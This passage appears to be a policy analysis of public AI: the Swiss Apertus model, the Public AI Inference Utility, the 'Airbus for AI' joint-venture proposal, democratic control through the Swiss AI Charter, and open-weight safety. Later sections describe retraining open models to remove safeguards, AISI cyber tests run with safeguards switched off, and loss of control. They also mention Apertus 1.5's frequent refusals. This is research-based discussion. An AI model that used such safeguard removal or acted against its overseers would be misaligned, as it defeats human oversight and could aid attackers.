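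By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its developers knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of official documents to Apertus, a change that keeps sensitive papers away from commercial providers. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested the model for a city information service, has not yet used it for clients because its answers stray too far from the sources.

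Ticino runs its translation service in-house, so the model can be useful without the Utility. Smaller versions will make this easier. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to imitate the 8-billion-parameter one, using less than 12% of the computation the original needed. They then compressed the smaller models to fit on devices such as phones.

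### A public service on Amazon's machines

The Utility has shown that a small nonprofit can offer one country's public model to people in other countries for more than a year. It has also added models from other public institutions, including Spain's ALIA. Its independence from big tech companies is more doubtful. Public AI promised donors in its *Inference Partners FAQ* that the pilot would show public AI working "outside the orbit of big tech", but Amazon then supplied much of the compute, as well as the login service, the safety filter and the database.

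Jourdan and colleagues stress that the Zurich servers kept users' data within Swiss jurisdiction. In the Airbus proposal, however, Tan and his co-authors describe services from global cloud companies as "sovereignty-washing" when they carry a national label but give the country no real control. They also warn that a foreign government could order a company to cut off service. Both objections apply to the Zurich arrangement. The Utility is still safer than a customer with no other supplier. It has hosts elsewhere and its main programs are open source, so it could move, but it would have to replace the Amazon services and find the capacity.

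Donations are also an uncertain basis for a utility. As the first AWS credit period ended in November 2025, the team began adding Intel-backed servers, which were still in Amazon's cloud. AWS and Intel gain publicity and possible customers from the project, but either could lose interest. Tan has argued that commercial hosting of open models might not last, but donated hosting might not last either.

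The team's case for the Utility also depends on the claim that national supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock. That claim became less clear in July 2026, when CSCS launched its own inference service for Apertus 1.5. The service is open only to CSCS users and, through them, Swiss academics, but a public centre that can serve them might one day serve others.

### The Airbus proposal

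Airbus began in the late 1960s, when European governments saw that their separate aircraft makers could not match Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany, and later the UK and Spain, pooled money and divided the work. Britain made wings, for instance, and Germany made fuselages. In May 2025, the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Europe needs its own AI infrastructure* (2025) announced an article in which the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle recommended Airbus as a model for European AI. She also wrote in the Gulf Times about a Europe-focused brief with Tan and Brandon Jackson. *Airbus for AI* (2025), by Tan, Jackson, Coyle and the technologist Robin Berjon, then extended the idea to middle powers around the world.

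The "Airbus for AI" proposal starts from what it calls the middle powers' dilemma. A country can buy access to American models, but most of the profit and control stay abroad. It can subsidize a national champion, but customers may not come and a foreign company may buy it. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France, its home country, and the American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo, which had used publicly funded supercomputers. A country can also fund a national laboratory, which creates public value but seldom a product that people use.

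Tan and his co-authors propose a Public AI Company, a joint venture in which each country takes part through its own laboratory or firm. The members would pool the expensive work of pre-training, along with compute, expertise, branding and product strategy, and offer developers one API. Each national body would adapt the shared models to its own language and culture, run them in local data centres and deal with its own public. The co-authors compare these bodies to national airlines that buy Airbus planes and fly them under their own flags.

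They advise starting with "four labs, not twenty", and think two would be enough for a first test. They also advise against starting with a $2 billion frontier model, since good open models already exist. Ten people with three months and about 100,000 GPU hours, worth some $150,000, could build a first product on those models and find out whether anyone wants it. The Utility, which launched a month later with existing open models and $124,000 in AWS credits, looks much like this first step.

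The brief's appendix acknowledges that AI differs from aerospace. In the 1960s, aircraft makers had a few large customers, many of them close to governments, which could help guarantee sales. AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers, who can switch quickly. The appendix concludes that governments will have to help on the supply side, by paying for compute, talent and models. The main text still recommends that states promise to buy the company's services. Such promises would help, but they could not make the public prefer the company's chatbot.

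Politics may be the harder problem. Tan and his co-authors warn that member governments will favour their own firms, and cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project troubled by infighting. They oppose permanent national quotas. But a country that pays for a joint project usually wants part of the work, and Airbus satisfied its members partly by giving each a speciality. Tan and his co-authors also ask for steady long-term funding and a plan to shut the company down if it fails to deliver. A government could reasonably want both, though staff and customers may hesitate to commit to a company with a shutdown plan.

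### Running AI like a water company

Each country could run its national body as a public utility. A regulator would let it earn a fixed return on its data centres and other infrastructure, and in exchange it would have to offer everyone an affordable API. If the regulator allowed 6% on a $1 billion data centre, the utility could make a profit of $60 million in the first year, however many questions it answered. It would therefore have little reason to lock users in or hoard their data.

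A utility also recovers the cost of what it builds. Spread over 30 years, $1 billion comes to about $33 million a year. Tan and his co-authors suggest two or three years for AI because models go out of date quickly, which raises the annual figure to at least $333 million. A water company can pass these costs on to households that have no other supply. An AI utility's customers could leave for a cheaper or better commercial model, and taxpayers would have to cover the loss. The utility model suits a monopoly, but a public AI company would enter the market as a small competitor.

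### Whether middle powers could afford it

The brief says the G7 countries publicly committed more than $18 billion to AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025. That would pay for several $2 billion models, but the G7 includes the United States, and governments have spread the money over many projects. To stay at the frontier, a company also has to keep training new models and serve them to millions of people. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has estimated that a serious attempt by middle powers would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, roughly fourteen times the annual rate of those G7 commitments.

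Tan and his co-authors expected private investment in frontier training to taper off, which would have left an opening for a newcomer, but it has kept growing. Tan and Jacob Taylor have drawn up a 36-month plan for what they call "AI multilateralism", but a joint laboratory that aimed at the frontier could easily spend its first three years falling further behind. One engineer who works with Apertus told Swissinfo that the model was already about two years behind the best American ones when it launched. The proposal is much more plausible if the aim is a good, dependable model that members control, which is closer to what Schlag wants from Apertus.

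The OECD's AI website has listed the Public AI Company among proposals for new institutions, but there is no public sign yet that a government has invested in one. Some of the cooperation it was meant to bring about has started anyway. Swiss public institutions paid to pre-train Apertus, and AI Singapore adapted a version of it to Southeast Asian languages for SEA-LION. This is the division of labour that Tan and his co-authors proposed, and it needed only an open licence. A joint company would matter more for the next round of pre-training, which the Swiss still pay for largely alone.

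## Democratic control of public AI and the risks of open models

Tan and his collaborators define public AI as requiring that the public have ultimate control. Public funding doesn't guarantee this, because a country can pay for a model without giving its citizens any say in it. Whether the public can have control depends on who makes which decisions, and on how much effect those decisions have once anyone can download the model.

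### Who would decide

The Public AI Network calls for "binding and meaningful oversight". It says that in healthy democracies, a public regulator could oversee developers, or public institutions could develop the models themselves. It also mentions data cooperatives and citizens' assemblies as ways to give more people formal power. The Network covers this in a few sentences and doesn't say which decisions each body would make, though the nature of each body suggests which ones.

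A regulator could require AI developers to undergo audits, set conditions on price and access, or block the release of a dangerous model. But it would struggle to make a developer build something new, such as a good model for Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. A public laboratory could build one, because the government that funds it can decide whether to train a model and for whom. However, voters would influence the laboratory only through ministers and directors, who may have other priorities.

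A data cooperative pools its members' data and lets them decide together who may use it. Patients could use one to refuse a developer access to their medical records, or to set terms for using them. They would have the most power before training begins. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau et al., 2023), an early paper on public AI that Tan co-wrote, notes that removing an improper item from the training data afterwards could mean retraining the whole model at massive expense.

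A citizens' assembly brings together residents, usually drawn by lot, to hear evidence and deliberate. It suits questions of value, such as what a public chatbot should say about assisted suicide. Developers are bound by its conclusions only if a law or their own statutes require it.

Some decisions are too technical for democratic control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines AI with blockchains, describes low-level choices about a model's architecture as unsuitable for community control. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that government control may overlook local knowledge and that citizen control needs technical expertise, strong institutions and ways to resolve conflicts. People can more easily judge a model's behavior, such as how it answers and what it refuses.

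Vincent and colleagues claim that public AI has an "enforceable" form of democratic input built in, whereas most proposals for such input concern models that private companies control. They leave the form of input to each country, and suggest public hearings, learning from citizens' interactions with the model, or a plain vote. A vote can bind a developer, but a developer who learns what people want from their interactions can still ignore it.

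### Self-government for a chatbot

Tan had already helped design detailed procedures for online groups to govern themselves, but his main papers on public AI do not apply that work, *Modular Politics*, to AI models. Metagov's projects include both PolicyKit and the Inference Utility, which would fit together quite well, but nobody appears to have combined them.

The Utility's own team wrote the national system prompts for Switzerland and Singapore. If Swiss users could amend theirs, any member could propose a change, members could vote on it through a Module, and a randomly chosen jury could review complaints about particular answers. A Monitor could publish how often the model refused requests. A new prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, so members could try a rule for a month and then repeal it. Pre-training is far too expensive to repeat for such trials.

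*Modular Politics* has no remedy when the platform's owner overrules its users, and public ownership could provide one. The work on public AI specifies who should have ultimate control but gives little detail about how they would exercise it from week to week, which *Modular Politics* would supply.

The arrangement would still have limits. A prompt changes a model's behaviour less deeply than training does, and the people who vote on the prompt would be a small, self-selected part of the Swiss public, much like the volunteer jurors in the sculpture group.

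### The Swiss AI Charter

Apertus is the best available test of public control, because public institutions funded and built it. Its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter with eleven articles on matters such as personal autonomy and sustainability, to reflect Swiss traditions of direct democracy, privacy and collective decision-making. They then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found average agreement of 97% with the charter's principles, according to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

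The survey's main weakness is that few people object to personal autonomy or sustainability in the abstract. They disagree when two principles conflict, for instance when a user asks for information that might harm them, and broad agreement with a charter doesn't settle such cases. The survey's size is a smaller problem, because if the respondents were a random sample, chance would shift a figure of 97% by only about three percentage points.

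The survey also gave respondents no power. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes an OpenAI programme on democratic input because participation was "purely advisory" and the company kept control. The Swiss survey was also advisory. The developers drafted the charter, chose how to consult people about it and decided what to do with the results.

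To turn the charter into behaviour, they asked Apertus about controversial issues during post-training and had another model, Qwen3-32B, score how well each answer followed the charter. Training rewarded high-scoring answers and penalized low-scoring ones. In practice, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba interpreted the Swiss charter. Its scores may have been sensible, but Sanders and Schneier describe no stage at which Swiss citizens could check or overrule them. The sculpture group in *Modular Politics* had the same problem before it set up juries.

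Sanders and Schneier find that Apertus is largely independent of Swiss political institutions by design. Its scientists do not want to be obliged to take political input or to give up authority over their project. Sanders and Schneier point out that citizens may expect more oversight of a public utility, such as a water agency. Their criticism is credible because they admire the project and are among the earliest advocates of public AI.

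The scientists have a reasonable case too. A governing party that could rewrite the charter might make the model's answers flatter the government, and universities have good reasons to keep politicians out of research. But the scientists' independence contradicts the claim that public AI comes with enforceable democratic input. Swiss citizens could still press parliament to cut the funding, or force a national vote through a popular initiative, but these real powers are very blunt ways to change how a chatbot answers.

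The developers plan to revise the charter through a broader democratic process. They will also work with a new cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, which could give users a formal say if it opened membership to the public and had some authority over the model as well as the service.

Tan told Sanders and Schneier that he does not believe most countries have the capacity or interest to build their own large model. If he is right, most people who use public AI will depend on a model that another country's institutions control. For example, AI Singapore can adapt Apertus for Southeast Asia, but Singaporeans have no vote on the Swiss charter.

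### "Ultimate control" and "political favor"

Tan's proposals are in tension over democratic control. In the white paper, he and his collaborators want developers to change direction in response to public feedback and oversight, but in the Airbus proposal, he and his colleagues want the leaders of the Public AI Company to base commercial decisions on "customer needs, not political favor".

The case for political control starts with the difference between customers and the public. Someone who cannot afford a service, or whose employer uses it to screen job applicants, has an interest in how it works but may never be its customer. Taxpayers would also carry much of the financial risk. If the company answered only to the market, it could use public money to make the same choices as a private one.

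The argument for focusing on the product is that control over a model is worth very little if nobody uses it. Tan and colleagues cite Gaia-X and Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt, as projects in which politics interfered with sound commercial decisions. A company that needed several governments to agree before each release could not keep up with private competitors. Vincent and colleagues likewise warned that public AI risks irrelevance if it is not competitive.

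The conflict is narrower than the two phrases suggest. The white paper praises the BBC, which has a public charter but makes its own programmes. Ostrom's distinction between constitutional choice and everyday decisions supports a similar division of control. Elected bodies could set the company's purpose, its duties to users and the limits on what it may release, and managers could run the product within those rules.

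Some decisions would belong to both sides, though. A manager could call the frequent refusals of Apertus 1.5 a product fault, while a regulator could call them a reasonable safety margin. How a model answers questions about immigration also involves both customer satisfaction and politics. Tan and colleagues don't say who would make the final decision in such cases.

The company's structure makes this harder, because its members would share pre-training and then adapt the model separately. In *Position*, a version of the paper on open source, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) say that developers make critical safety decisions during pre-training and data curation. National publics would therefore have most influence over the later stages, after the consortium had settled some of the most important questions.

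### What happens after release

Public control of any kind weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer that hosts its own model can block a user, correct a fault or shut the service down, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or protect the safeguards in them. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even if a model's creator trains it not to hack, anyone can retrain it to hack.

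This worry now applies to existing models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the International AI Safety Report warned that future open-weight releases would probably help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found its cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in CAISI's comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that open-weight models from most of 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability, and by July 2026 it found that the gap had narrowed.

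Closed models have since become more capable. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on tests of OpenAI's models in a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberate weak point. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. AISI also switched off the public versions' safeguards, which makes the test more relevant to open models because anyone who downloads a model can try to do the same. If open-weight models stay four to ten months behind, one with similar abilities could appear between spring and autumn 2027.

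There is less evidence on biological attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government institutes now treat AI-enabled biological or chemical terrorism as a credible concern. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues, in response, that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that governments would clamp down after a small first attack that used AI. It acknowledges that this argument is weaker if AI improves so fast that the first attack is not small.

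### The case for openness

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models on the site Interconnects, offers a useful recent defence of them. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, which scored higher than leading American models on one test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company later released the weights. More than a month after that, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that people had exaggerated the danger.

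A wave of serious software flaws then came to light in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but admits he is "nervous about it". He stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that open models also help defenders. His evidence counts against the prediction of immediate disaster, but it covers only a few months and one level of ability, so it is much weaker evidence about an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

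Openness has other benefits that don't depend on this dispute. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, while outside auditors of a closed one often cannot tell whether they are testing the version that customers use. Anyone with the weights can keep using a model after its maker changes the terms or goes out of business. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to decide what everyone else may do with AI, which is one of Tan's main concerns.

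*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers share a model's weights more widely the safer they have shown it to be. Z.ai's early restrictions on GLM-5.3 were a little like this. Partial access gives defenders a head start, but the final release cannot be undone, so somebody still has to decide whether a model is safe enough.

### What Tan's papers say about safety

Vincent, Tan and their colleagues recognized in 2023 that people could use capable models to create dangerous substances or find weaknesses in computer systems. They described two ways to prevent this, monitoring how people use a model or governing how developers create it, and wrote that public AI emphasizes the second. Governing creation can help if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. It is less reliable once the weights are public, because a user can train the model further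 on whatever the developers left out.

The white paper argues that companies in a race cut corners, and that public builders could set higher standards for others to adopt or for governments to require. This is plausible for a modest public service, but a Public AI Company that had to keep up with OpenAI would face much the same pressure to cut corners. The Airbus proposal also holds that a consortium of states is better for AI safety than control by one country or organization. Tan and colleagues cite other work for this claim without explaining it. A consortium might stop one government from misusing a model, but it could no more recall released weights than a single owner could.

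In the Airbus proposal, Tan and his co-authors suggest a national commission that would have independent experts check a public AI utility for misuse risk. A small charge on the utility's revenue would pay for the checks. In *Position*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues add that governments could make access for auditors a condition of public funding. They cite a scale of assurance that runs from level 1, limited outside tests, to level 4, checks strong enough to support an international treaty. They think public AI could make levels 3 and 4 normal.

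Audits before release could prevent the publication of a dangerous model if somebody has the power and the will to withhold it. The Airbus proposal is unclear about this. It suggests regulators might let a utility earn a return on new infrastructure in exchange for "open-weights releases or independent audits". Read literally, that wording would let a utility qualify by publishing a model that nobody had independently audited.

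The passage in *Position* that comes closest to addressing the objection is called "Open Does Not Mean Safe". Tan, Vincent and colleagues write that open models are often less safe than closed ones because volunteers and poorly funded groups cannot sustain safety work. They conclude that public institutions should support that work and that private companies should make safety commitments. But funding would not enable anyone to recall a capable open model after its release. This danger is not among the five opposing views they answer, and Tan does not appear to have answered it elsewhere. These papers also do not discuss in any detail the possibility of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the people who run it.

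### Hosting without releasing

Their work suggests a partial answer. Vincent and colleagues noted that transparency can conflict with safety, and discussed public bodies that might publish summary statistics about a model but not all its weights. Public AI, as they define it, does not have to be open-weight. A public institution could run a powerful model for everyone and let approved researchers study it on secure machines, without releasing the weights.

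Public hosting would make this choice easier. Public laboratories often release weights because they have no other way to reach users, which Tan and his collaborators have treated mainly as a funding problem. With a public inference service to rely on, a laboratory could withhold a dangerous model's weights and still serve the public. Hosted safeguards sometimes fail, but the operator can repair them. However, hosting would weaken outside scrutiny and give the operator more power, making independent oversight more necessary.

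The objection is weak for today's public models. Anyone can download Apertus and avoid the Utility's filters, but this adds very little to the danger because criminals can already download much more capable models from Z.ai and others.

An open model at the frontier would carry more risk, especially if companies stopped releasing weights. Tan, Vincent and colleagues cite reports that Meta is moving towards closed models, and treat such withdrawals as a reason for public investment. But the same withdrawals would make it more dangerous to release a public model's weights. If the strongest private models were all closed, an open public model of similar strength would give attackers capabilities they could not get elsewhere.
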